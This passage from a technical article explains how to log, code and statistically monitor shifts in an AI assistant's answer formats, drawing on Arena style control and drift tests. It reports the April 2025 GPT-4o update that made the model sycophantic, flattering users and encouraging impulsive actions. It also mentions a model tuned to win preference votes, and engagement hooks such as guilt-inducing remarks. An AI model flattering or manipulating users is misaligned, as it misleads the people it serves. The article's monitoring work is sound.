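With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied ChatGPT's latest model for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, and Li and colleagues call Markdown's effects secondary. This is a reason to doubt that the reward models' consistent preference for bold simply reflects what users want, although win rates on edited pairs and regression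 coefficients measure different things.

An April 2025 extension, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In Arena's results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Claude 3.7 rose in the adjusted ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had tuned that version for this kind of contest. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

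Style control now seems to be the default for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard returned to rankings without style control by default in August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026 it added two more terms to the regression for votes that begin in an ordinary one-model chat, to account for an advantage for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation.

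One objection to style control is that it can remove real quality. A good answer to a hard question may need to be long, and a table may be the clearest way to compare four laptops. Li and colleagues partly accept this objection. Their analysis is observational, and they point out that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient may absorb some of the explanation's benefit.

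The regression estimates every model's strength at the same time as the style effects, so a model that is always better and always longer need not lose credit for being better. But if a model writes more when it has more to explain, and wins those votes because of the explanation, the regression overestimates the effect of length alone and lowers the scores of all wordy models too much. Randomised trials, which Li and colleagues said they hoped to run, would settle the question. Until then, the adjusted score is a useful second measurement, but not a pure measure of substance. If a new version of an assistant gains on the ordinary leaderboard but not on the adjusted one, style is the first cause to check.

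These style effects do not seem to change quickly. LMArena (2025) found them fairly stable between April and July 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval ratings changing a widely used assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

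The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the published account does not include a test of the ratings signal on its own. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

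Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small random group of users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

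OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, so the test results were not fully independent of the training. A good result showed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the answers had become better for users. The laptop shop would have the same problem if it trained its assistant on approval ratings and then used approval ratings to judge whether its new comparison tables were an improvement.

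After two days of monitoring, OpenAI was convinced by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

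The episode concerned tone much more than layout. OpenAI's account gives no figures on lists, tables or bold text, so readers can't tell from it whether those also changed. But the episode shows that a company can add an approval signal, see users approve of the result, and still miss a change in how its assistant presents answers because none of its tests measures that change.

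## What to record and how to describe each format

An analyst who asks in June why the shop's laptop assistant shows so many comparisons can use only the data the shop has saved since January. Counts of screens and sales are enough to chart the rise, but to explain it, the analyst also needs to know what else the assistant could have shown each customer and how likely it was to show each alternative.

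### One complete record

The record below covers a single request. The shop's policy shows a random format to 20% of customers and its current favourite to the rest. The favourite is the highlighted comparison on desktops and the plain list on phones. Two formats are available, so a desktop customer has a 10% chance of seeing the list.

| Field | Value in this record | What goes wrong without it |
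|---|---|---|
| Event ID and time | 7f3a92; 14 June 2026, 10:42 | Nobody can match a later sale or return to this screen |
| Context | Desktop; returning customer; wants a laptop for university under $900 | A change in customers looks like a policy change |
| Content available | A: $599, 8 GB, 1.9 kg, 8 hours, relevance .62, margin $40. B: $849, 16 GB, 1.3 kg, 12 hours, relevance .91, margin $70. C: $749, 16 GB, 1.8 kg, 9 hours, relevance .70, margin $95. D: $879, 16 GB, 1.4 kg, 11 hours, relevance .74, margin $110 | A new product line looks like a policy change |
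| Eligible formats | Plain list; highlighted comparison. Not eligible: picture grid (no photo of C) | A change in the menu looks like a change in what the policy favours |
| Format chosen | Plain list | Nobody can tell the policy's choice from a later override |
| Propensity | List 0.10, comparison 0.90 | A format gets credit for the customers who tend to see it |
| Screen rendered | List in the order A, C, B, D; template 12; three rows visible without scrolling | Overrides, redesigns and loading failures stay hidden |
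| Versions | Format policy 88; assistant model 5.1; reward model 17; system prompt 41; random seed 7f3a92 | Nobody can date a change or replay the decision |
| Experiment arm | None (ordinary traffic) | Test traffic distorts the mix of formats |
| Outcomes | Bought B at 11:05; no rating; not returned by 14 July | Sales count, but regrets don't |

The chosen format and the rendered screen need separate fields because other software often has the last word. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN home page. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place over the system's choice, and a typical log would record only the editors' story. The probability beside it then belonged to a different story. Personalizer, a commercial Microsoft service of the same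 kind, had a setting for this problem. Microsoft's *Rank* tells programmers to switch it on if later code might override the choice or the user might never see it. According to Microsoft's *Defer event activation*, the program then confirms the event once the user has seen the result. (The company set Personalizer's retirement for 1 October 2026 and recommends an open-source successor, as Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* explains.)

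Version numbers have to cover the system prompt as well as the model. When OpenAI undid its GPT-4o update, it changed the prompt before it restored the old model, so a log with only the model's version would have missed the first change. The Decision Service saved every policy under its own ID and used each event's key to seed the random choice, which let engineers replay past decisions exactly and trace a poor MSN model to a bug in the learning software.

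Outcomes need a fixed waiting time, because otherwise choices that earn quick clicks look better than they are. The Decision Service waited equally long after every choice, ten minutes at MSN, before it passed the result to the learner. The laptop shop would need at least two waiting times, perhaps a day for purchases and 30 days for returns.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such faults matter by damaging part of a day's MSN data in several ways and training a policy on each damaged version. They then compared each policy's estimated performance on the damaged data with its estimated performance on clean data from later that day. With undamaged training data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

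| Fault | Ratio between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| The context included a marker for the story the system chose | 8.7 |
| Overrides replaced 10% of the choices, but the old probabilities stayed | 3.0 |
| Users' demographic details were missing | 2.4 |
| Clicks on the two most popular stories arrived early | 1.3 |
| Default values replaced 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 |

The worst fault came from an extra field. A shop would make the same mistake if it accidentally added "saw a comparison today" to the customer's context before saving it. The context field should contain only a copy of the information the policy had when it chose the format, not a link to a customer profile that other programs keep updating.

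### Weighting each outcome by its propensity

The eligible formats and their propensities are the hardest fields to reconstruct later and the most important to the analysis. The list of eligible formats shows whether a format was absent because the policy avoided it or because designers had ruled it out. Propensities let an analyst estimate lift from ordinary traffic, even though the policy shows different formats to different kinds of customer.

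The *inverse-propensity estimate* of the average outcome if everyone saw format *f* is

*V*(*f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [*r*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ], adding up only the customers who saw *f*

where *N* is the number of all customers, *r*ᵢ is the outcome for customer *i* (one for a purchase, zero otherwise) and *p*ᵢ is the propensity of the format that customer saw. The lift of the comparison over the list is *V*(comparison) − *V*(list).

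Suppose 5,000 phone users and 5,000 desktop users ask for laptops:

| Device | Format | Propensity | Customers | Purchases | Weighted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | List | 0.9 | 4,500 | 90 | 100 |
| Phone | Comparison | 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Desktop | List | 0.1 | 500 | 30 | 300 |
| Desktop | Comparison | 0.9 | 4,500 | 270 | 300 |

In a simple count, the comparison has 280 purchases from 5,000 customers (5.6%) and the list has 120 from 5,000 (2.4%), so the comparison seems to more than double sales. But desktop users buy more, and they mostly see comparisons. Weighting corrects for this. A desktop purchase after the list, which had a propensity of 0.1, counts ten times, because for every desktop customer who saw the list, about nine similar ones saw the comparison. After weighting, each format has 400 purchases per 10,000 customers (4%), so the lift is zero.

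These weights make the estimates less certain. The estimate for the list is 4%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.1 points, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 30 desktop purchases that count ten times each. The interval for the comparison is about plus or minus 0.7 points.

The problem gets much worse when a system makes several choices at once, because the probability of the whole combination is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) published a log of 103 million adverts from Criteo, in which the system filled one to six slots with products. The average weight was 12 for adverts with one slot and 3.5 billion for those with six, and the researchers restricted their main tests to one slot. It helps to study one formatting feature at a time.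 If an assistant makes ten independent yes-or-no choices about a page, each with even odds, the probability of any complete page is about one in a thousand, but the probability of a box around one laptop is still a half.

These published applications concern news stories and advertised products, and others concern spelling corrections and clothes. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the system chooses, but applying it to presentation formats goes beyond these published uses.

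### Missing formats and wrong probabilities

Now suppose the policy stops exploring on desktops and always shows the comparison there. The list keeps only its 100 weighted purchases from phones, so its estimate drops from 4% to 1%, although customers would respond to it as before. More data won't correct this. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate falls short by exactly the reward that the missing choices would have brought. Here, half of all customers use desktops and 6% of them would buy after seeing a list, so the estimate is three percentage points too low.

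Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for systems that learn from such logs: ruling out choices the log doesn't cover, predicting the missing rewards from similar cases, and considering only policies that rarely make choices outside the log's coverage. They find the last especially effective. An analyst who is only monitoring can simply report a lift for phones and give no estimate for desktops.

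A policy that never randomises has this gap everywhere. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods that rely on randomness are severely biased when the logged system did not randomise. Wang and colleagues favour a fixed live policy for search, which would produce such a log. Randomising a small share of traffic fixes this.

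Wrong probabilities can create a large apparent lift where none exists. If the log for the original table gave desktop propensities of 0.2 for the list and 0.8 for the comparison, when the true figures were 0.1 and 0.9, the list's estimate would fall to 2.5% and the comparison's would rise to about 4.4%. Errors in small propensities matter most, because the same error of 0.1 halves the weight of a desktop purchase after the list but adds only an eighth to the weight of one after the comparison.

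Simple arithmetic can catch many of these errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, call checking the propensities one of the most critical steps in their work on a search engine's spelling corrections. One of their tests compares the number of times an option appeared with the number its recorded probabilities imply. A propensity of 0.8 implies 4,000 comparisons among 5,000 desktop users, give or take about 30, but the shop showed 4,500. Lefortier and colleagues instead check that the weights average 1 over all customers. For the list, the average would be 0.75 with the wrong probabilities and 0.5 if desktops never showed it. Neither test catches every error, and a stricter method is to save the random seed and repeat the draw.

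Randomising with equal odds gives the best worst-case precision, but Li and colleagues warn that it can expose users to bad options, and they prefer random variation close to the existing policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) likewise assumes that a firm will want to protect users' experience during data collection. MSN randomised 33% of its choices. The shop's 20% rule keeps every propensity at 0.1 or above with two formats, but adding two more would lower the minimum to 0.05 and double the largest weight.

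### Getting a propensity from the system

Unlike the shop's rule, Thompson sampling doesn't give its probabilities directly. As Hill and colleagues point out, the software makes a draw without calculating how often each layout would win it. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, estimated these probabilities for ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer, by repeating the draw many times with the saved parameters and counting the winners. Their public log covers a week in which some screens were chosen by Thompson sampling and others purely at random, so researchers can use one set to predict the results of the other and check the prediction.

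Format probabilities are harder to record for chat assistants. The probability of a table is the combined probability of every possible answer that contains one, and there are too many to add up. An analyst could estimate it by sending the saved request to the same version of the assistant 200 times and counting the tables. If the true propensity were 0.1, the count would usually fall between 16 and 24, giving a weight between about 8 and 12. Because each estimate takes 200 calls, this method suits a sample of requests rather than all of them. It also doesn't separate format from content, since an assistant may write a table because it has more facts to give. A cleaner design is to draw the format at random first, record its probability, and instruct the assistant to use it.

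Older logs may lack propensities, but the shop can often recover them if it still has the decision rule and its inputs. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) cites work by Narita and Yata showing that any known rule with a random element or a cut-off is in effect an experiment. If the rule is also lost, only statistical methods remain. *Beyond IPS* (2026) tests a substitute for the missing propensities in advertising systems that choose in several stages. The method uses a classifier and a reward model trained on the logs, and caps the weights so that a few records can't dominate. Such methods can't supply evidence about a format that nobody saw.

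### Turning formats into features

Recording only a label such as "comparison" is too coarse, because designers may redesign the table and keep the name. Labels alone also prevent learning across similar formats, a limitation that Hill and colleagues acknowledge in their layout bandit. Criteo's log has more than 8,500 types of banner. The 100 most common account for about 80% of adverts, but the rest are too rare to study one by one. Criteo describes each type by its attributes, such as the number of products, the shape, the background colour and whether there is a call to action.

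For a shop or an assistant, the following features cover most of what can sway a choice:

| Feature | What to store | Suitable coder |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | List, table, cards, chart or prose; number of columns | Rule |
| Comparison set | Items that appear together, and available items left out | Rule |
| Clearly inferior option | Whether one is present, and which item it flatters | Rule, if the attributes are numbers |
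| Scale and units | $849 or about $35 a month; any range or average alongside | Rule for templates, model for free text |
| Axis range | Lowest and highest value on each chart axis | Rule |
| Order | Agreement with relevance, price and margin | Rule |
| Highlighting | Items with a badge, box, bold type or larger picture | Rule for templates, model for free text |
| Defaults | Options already ticked; initial sorting and filters | Rule |
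| Prompts to continue | Follow-up questions, buttons and teasers | Model |

A *decoy* is a clearly inferior option that makes a similar but better one look attractive. In the sample record, laptop D costs more than B, weighs more, has a shorter battery life and has the same memory. But D is lighter than A and C and has a longer battery life than either. A rule can therefore flag D as a decoy for B, because D is worse than B on at least one recorded attribute and better on none, which isn't true of D compared with A or C. The rule can go wrong if D is better in a way that customers value but the shop doesn't record, such as having a better keyboard.

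For text, Chen, Liu and colleagues define a decoy in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) as a search result that is similar to another but not nearly identical, is far less relevant, and appears no more than five places away. They found 2,317 such pairs in the logs of three laboratory studies of Chinese search users. With position, task and user held constant, the odds of a click on the better result were 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4 times as high in the three studies when a decoy was present. The decoys were not assigned at random, so other differences between the pages could explain part of the increase. The definition is still useful because a program can apply it to every page.

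Relevant products may also be profitable, so only pairs on which relevance and margin disagree can show which one the order favors. The sample has two such pairs, because B is more relevant than C and D, but C and D each earn the shop more. The list puts C above B and B above D, so one pair follows margin and the other follows relevance, as one might expect from a list sorted by price. A single screen means little, but if the more profitable laptop came first in 50% of such pairs in January and 70% in June, the order would have moved toward margin.

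For charts, it helps to compare how large a difference looks with how large it is. For example, battery lives of 10 and 12 hours differ by 20%, but if a bar chart's axis starts at nine hours, the second bar is three times as long as the first. Storing the axis limits lets an analyst compute this exaggeration for every chart.

Prompts to continue are the hardest format to define. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a language model written instructions for finding "engagement hooks" in an assistant's replies. These hooks include cliffhangers, unresolved threads, remarks that make the user feel guilty for being away, and invitations to try something and report back. They also include "Feel free to reach out anytime", which many people would call ordinary politeness. A shop would do better to count each type separately, because in a combined count a new polite sign-off could look like an attempt to keep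 customers talking.

### Rules or a language model

Rules take little compute and give the same result every time. The style control that Li and colleagues describe for Chatbot Arena, for example, needs only simple counts. But if a new version of an assistant starts making its lists with typed bullet characters instead of Markdown hyphens, a rule that counts hyphens will wrongly show that lists have disappeared, so rules should run on the rendered screen where possible. Some features are also hard to count. Of the seven that Zhang and colleagues examined in chat answers, an affirmative tone is much harder to detect by matching characters than an exclamation mark.

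A language model can apply written definitions to text or screenshots. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models on 14 text-classification tasks from political science, with 100 texts each. The three researchers coded the same texts independently and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one for perfect agreement and zero for chance-level agreement. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the researchers averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

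Vague definitions make coding less reliable for both people and models. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task and added explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also improved, but two small ones got worse. The coders had no training and the tasks involved no screens, so this is only indirect evidence about coding formats.

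Closer evidence comes from work on *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate or mislead users. In *DarkBench* (2025), three language models coded chatbot replies, and the researchers compared the results with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which has the same reference points as alpha:

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
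| Brand bias | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sneaking | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Newer models may well do better, but the spread still matters because a team that switched its coder from Gemini to GPT-4o could see measured sycophancy jump even though the chatbot had not changed. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) found that an agent auditing websites detected visible elements reliably but struggled with hidden information, where its F1 score was 54.8%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found.) A model coder is therefore a safer choice for recording a visible badge than for noticing that a sorting control has disappeared.

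Before a model is relied on to code screens, two people should independently code a random sample, and the model should then code the same screens. Raw percentage agreement is misleading for rare features. If 5% of screens contain a decoy, a coder that always answers "no" agrees with a perfect human coder 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the cases on which several models disagree, since people usually disagree on those too. If cases are still in doubt after that, they give a range. For example, if 300 of 1,000 replies clearly contain a prompt to continue and 80 are debatable, the share is between 30% and 38%.

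The check of the coder's accuracy has to cover old and new formats separately. Suppose 30% of screens have a highlighted laptop in both January and June, but the coder finds 95% of the highlights in the old design and only 70% in the new one. The measured share falls from 28.5% to 21% entirely because the coder misses more of the new highlights.

It is just as important to keep the coder's version fixed. *OLAF* (2025) warns that providers can update a model's behaviour without changing its name. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends saving the prompt, model version, settings and time of each call, and considering an open-weight model on the researchers' own computers, which no provider can alter. The shop should also keep a few hundred human-coded screens and run the coder on them every month. If it has to replace the coder,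 it can recode the old screens with the new one, provided it has kept them. (Screens that a model generates from scratch need more of this checking, since no template fixes their features in advance.)

### Storage and privacy

Criteo's 103 million adverts take up 256 gigabytes, or about 2.5 kilobytes each, which compression reduces to about 340 bytes each. That includes the features of every candidate product, not just those displayed. Screenshots would take far more space, so a shop could keep them for a random sample of pages and store only the template version and content for the rest, which is enough to rebuild them.

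Another way to save space is to discard some uneventful records. Criteo kept every advert that led to a click and a random 10% of the others. This is harmless if the analyst counts each non-click that was kept ten times. Without that correction, click rates would come out nearly ten times too high.

Storing full contexts makes replay possible but puts privacy at risk, since a customer may mention an illness or a debt while asking for a laptop. ZOZOTOWN's public log replaces details such as age, gender and past clicks with hashes, which are scrambled codes. Hashing is weak protection for a field with few possible values, because anyone who knows the method can try them all. A shop could store "university, under $900" instead of the customer's words, delete the original text after a few weeks, and keep full requests only for a small, restricted sample for replay. It could also run the coder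 on its own computers to avoid sending customers' screens to another company.

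## Detecting a change in the mix of formats

Once the shop has coded its screens, the analyst can check whether the laptop assistant's mix of formats has really changed. A jump from 30% comparisons to 70% hardly needs statistics. Most drift is smaller or slower, and statistical tests can help the shop detect it in February rather than June.

### Comparing two periods

The simplest method takes one format at a time. Suppose 20% of 2,000 phone sessions showed a comparison in one week, and 22% of 2,000 did a month later. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

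(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

which here runs from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so chance could explain the rise.

With several formats, it helps to have one number for the whole mix. *Total variation* adds up the absolute changes in share and halves the result. It equals the smallest fraction of screens that would have to switch format to turn the old mix into the new one. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* compares each period's mix, *p* and *q*, with the average of the two, *m*:

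√{½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)}

Both measures run from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no format in common), but they react differently to a new format:

| Change | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists fall from 60% to 55%; comparisons rise from 40% to 45% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lists fall from 60% to 55%; comparisons stay at 40%; a new picture grid takes 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 |

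Total variation is easier to explain to a manager, while the Jensen-Shannon distance is more sensitive to formats that have just appeared. For data in categories, commercial monitoring tools mostly use a third measure, the Population Stability Index, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which applies such tools to the brands that chatbots recommend. The index is the sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*). The zero in the second row of the table makes it infinite. The analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on that number.

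None of these measures can be negative, so random variation pushes them above zero even when the mix hasn't changed. Two weeks of 2,000 sessions each, drawn from the same mix (60% lists, 30% comparisons, 10% grids), will show a total variation distance of about 0.016 on average. The analyst can estimate the distance that chance alone produces by shuffling the sessions between the two periods a thousand times and measuring the distance each time.

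A chat assistant's responses vary even when the request is the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and the rates were 2.8% and 7.0%. A shop that replays stored requests through two versions of its assistant should first run one version twice to measure this variation.

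### When a significant difference is trivial

Large samples cause the opposite problem. On a site with five million sessions a month, a rise from 20.0% to 20.1% is about four standard errors, with a p-value below .0001, but the rise affects only one session in a thousand. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research with very large samples, warns that p-values quickly approach zero in such data and reports that many papers relied only on a low p-value and the sign of an effect.

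The usual remedy is to choose in advance the smallest change worth investigating, say two points, and raise an alarm only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) builds such a tolerance into a test that sends the same prompts to two versions of a model.

Even with a tolerance, the standard error is often too small, because the formula assumes that each session is an independent draw from a fixed mix. In practice, advertising campaigns and stock shortages move the share a little every week. Suppose the shop has two million sessions a week and the share of comparisons normally varies around 20% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The standard error from sampling is 0.03 percentage points, so about 87% of ordinary weeks would fall outside limits of three standard errors.

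*Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives a correction that works for any weekly percentage. The analyst expresses each baseline week's share in standard errors from the mean, averages the size of the changes between consecutive weeks, and divides by 1.128 to convert that average into a standard deviation. The analyst then multiplies the limits' distance from the mean by the result. In this example, that distance grows from 0.08 points to about 1.5.

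### Why the overall mix is not enough

Opposite changes in different groups can cancel out, as with the students and office buyers mentioned earlier. If each group makes up half of the customers, and the share of comparisons rises from 20% to 35% for students but falls from 20% to 5% for office buyers, every measure above is zero.

Even without such a cancellation, the overall figure dilutes a change that affects only some customers. The table below assumes 2,000 sessions a week, split equally among ten contexts, and a starting share of 20%. It gives the size of each change in standard errors:

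| Rise in comparisons | In the overall share | Within an affected context |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points in one context | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 points in every context | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Each view misses a change that the other catches, so the shop needs both.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same dilution when monitoring quality scores that a language model gave to chat answers. The quality of answers fell on one topic, by one criterion. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the fall at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did detect it at the same rates. That experiment concerned quality rather than format, but the arithmetic of dilution is the same. (An overall share can also move because the proportions of students and office buyers change, which calls for a separate calculation.)

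### Slow drift

Suppose the share of comparisons on phones starts at 20% and rises by 0.2 points a week, with 2,000 phone sessions a week. The standard error of each week's share is about 0.89 points, more than four times the weekly rise, so comparing each week with the one before is almost useless.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction until they amount to something. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in the 1950s. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard form for detecting a rise:

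*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

Here *z*ₙ is how far week *n* lies above the baseline, in standard errors, and *k* is an allowance subtracted every week. Without the allowance, the sum would wander further from zero over time even if nothing had changed. The chart restarts from zero whenever the sum would go negative, so a long run of weeks near or below the baseline can't offset a later rise. It raises an alarm when *C*ₙ passes a threshold *h*.

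With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and leaving out random noise, the phone example goes like this:

| Week | Share | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 0.22 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 20.4% | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.6% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 21.0% | 1.12 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 21.2% | 1.34 | 0.84 | 2.02 |
| 7 | 21.4% | 1.57 | 1.07 | 3.09 |
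| 8 | 21.6% | 1.79 | 1.29 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 21.8% | 2.01 | 1.51 | 5.89 |

The alarm comes in week 9. A rule that triggers only when one week's share is more than three standard errors above the baseline gives no alarm until week 14, when the share has reached 22.8%. With real, noisy counts, either alarm could come some weeks earlier or later.

The chart doesn't buy this speed with extra false alarms. An approximation that Bourazas gives for the average time between false alarms is

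[exp(2*k*(*h* + 1.166)) − 2*k*(*h* + 1.166) − 1] / 2*k*²

which comes to about 938 weeks for these settings, compared with about 740 for the single-week rule. A second chart for falls would double the false alarms, to one every 469 weeks.

The single-week rule is still worth keeping for sudden changes. If the share jumped by four points overnight, that rule would give an alarm in the first week and the CUSUM in the second. The allowance should be half the shift that the shop wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. A shop with millions of sessions should measure *z* in units of ordinary week-to-week variation instead of standard errors, or the chart will give alarms for trivial shifts.

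These run lengths hold only if one week's deviation doesn't predict the next one's. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gave one every 38 when each period carried over half of the previous one's deviation. Deviations in the format mix probably do carry over, since a campaign that brings in desktop users may last a month. The standard remedy is to model the carry-over and chart only what the model doesn't predict.

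CUSUM performs even worse when the background never settles down. In the simulations of *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which monitored the prediction errors of artificial agents, it gave false alarms in more than 95% of cases with no drift. Some software calls the method the Page-Hinkley test, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows is mathematically equivalent, so it has the same problem. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a version of CUSUM that follows several shares at once, and warns that weekly proportions usually vary more than the model assumes, so the stated false-alarm rate may be too low.

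### Tests that survive daily checking

Ordinary significance tests are designed to be run once, but people tend to check a dashboard every day. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a trap, because anyone who keeps repeating such a test on an endless stream will eventually get a false alarm. Li measured the effect on streams of 1,200 items, using a rolling test at the 5% level to check whether a language-model judge had changed. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

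*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this, and they can be understood as bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that comparisons now make up more than 20% of phone screens. Her money is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the next screen is a comparison and by 0.875 whenever it isn't. If the true share is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, she has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often anyone checks. Her wealth is an *e-value*, and a shop that raises an alarm only when it reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

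If the share has really risen to 30%, the wealth reaches $20 after roughly 100 sessions. But the multipliers are 0.3/0.2 and 0.7/0.8, chosen for a rise to exactly 30%, and a gambler who used them against a share of 24% would slowly go broke. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, avoid having to guess by averaging over all possible mixes. For *K* formats with baseline shares θ, counts *S* and *n* sessions in total, the version that treats every mix as equally likely beforehand is

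e-value = (*K* − 1)! × Π *S*ᵢ! / [(*n* + *K* − 1)! × Π θᵢ^*S*ᵢ]

In one simulation, the baseline shares were 10%, 40% and 50%, and the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%. The test detected the difference at the 5% significance level after 144 observations. The test applies directly to format shares, although Lindon and Malek's examples are sign-ups, software errors and faulty experiments.

A bet that began long before the change has a handicap. After 1,000 ordinary sessions, the gambler with the 30% bet has almost nothing left and would need about 1,000 more to reach $20, instead of 100. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every session and adding up the wealth of all of them. If *L* is the latest multiplier, the total is simply

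*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

If the shop raises an alarm when *M* reaches a threshold *b*, false alarms are guaranteed to come at least *b* sessions apart on average. To limit them to one every ten years at 2,000 sessions a week, the shop would set *b* at about one million. It would then notice a rise to 30% within about 500 sessions, or two days, however long the mix had been stable before. This guarantee is weaker, though, because a false alarm will probably come eventually.

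The guarantee holds even when the share varies from day to day, as long as the chance of a comparison before the change never exceeds the baseline. The shop can therefore allow for small increases by making the game fair at 22% instead of 20%.

Li's comparison gives some reason to doubt that anytime-valid methods are worse in practice, though they have a reputation for being slow because they must allow for every possible stopping time. The anytime-valid betting test detected a subtle change of judge in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A Page-Hinkley test detected it in 8% and 40%, with its threshold set on 60 unchanged streams that the betting test did not need.

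### Watching many features at once

The nine features in the previous section, tracked in ten contexts, make 90 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 938 weeks on average, the shop will get one about every ten weeks and will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error among the charts. To get back to one false alarm every 938 weeks across all 90 charts, each CUSUM would need a threshold of about 9.5 instead of 5. In the example above, the higher threshold delays the alarm only from week 9 to week 11, because the deviations are growing by then.

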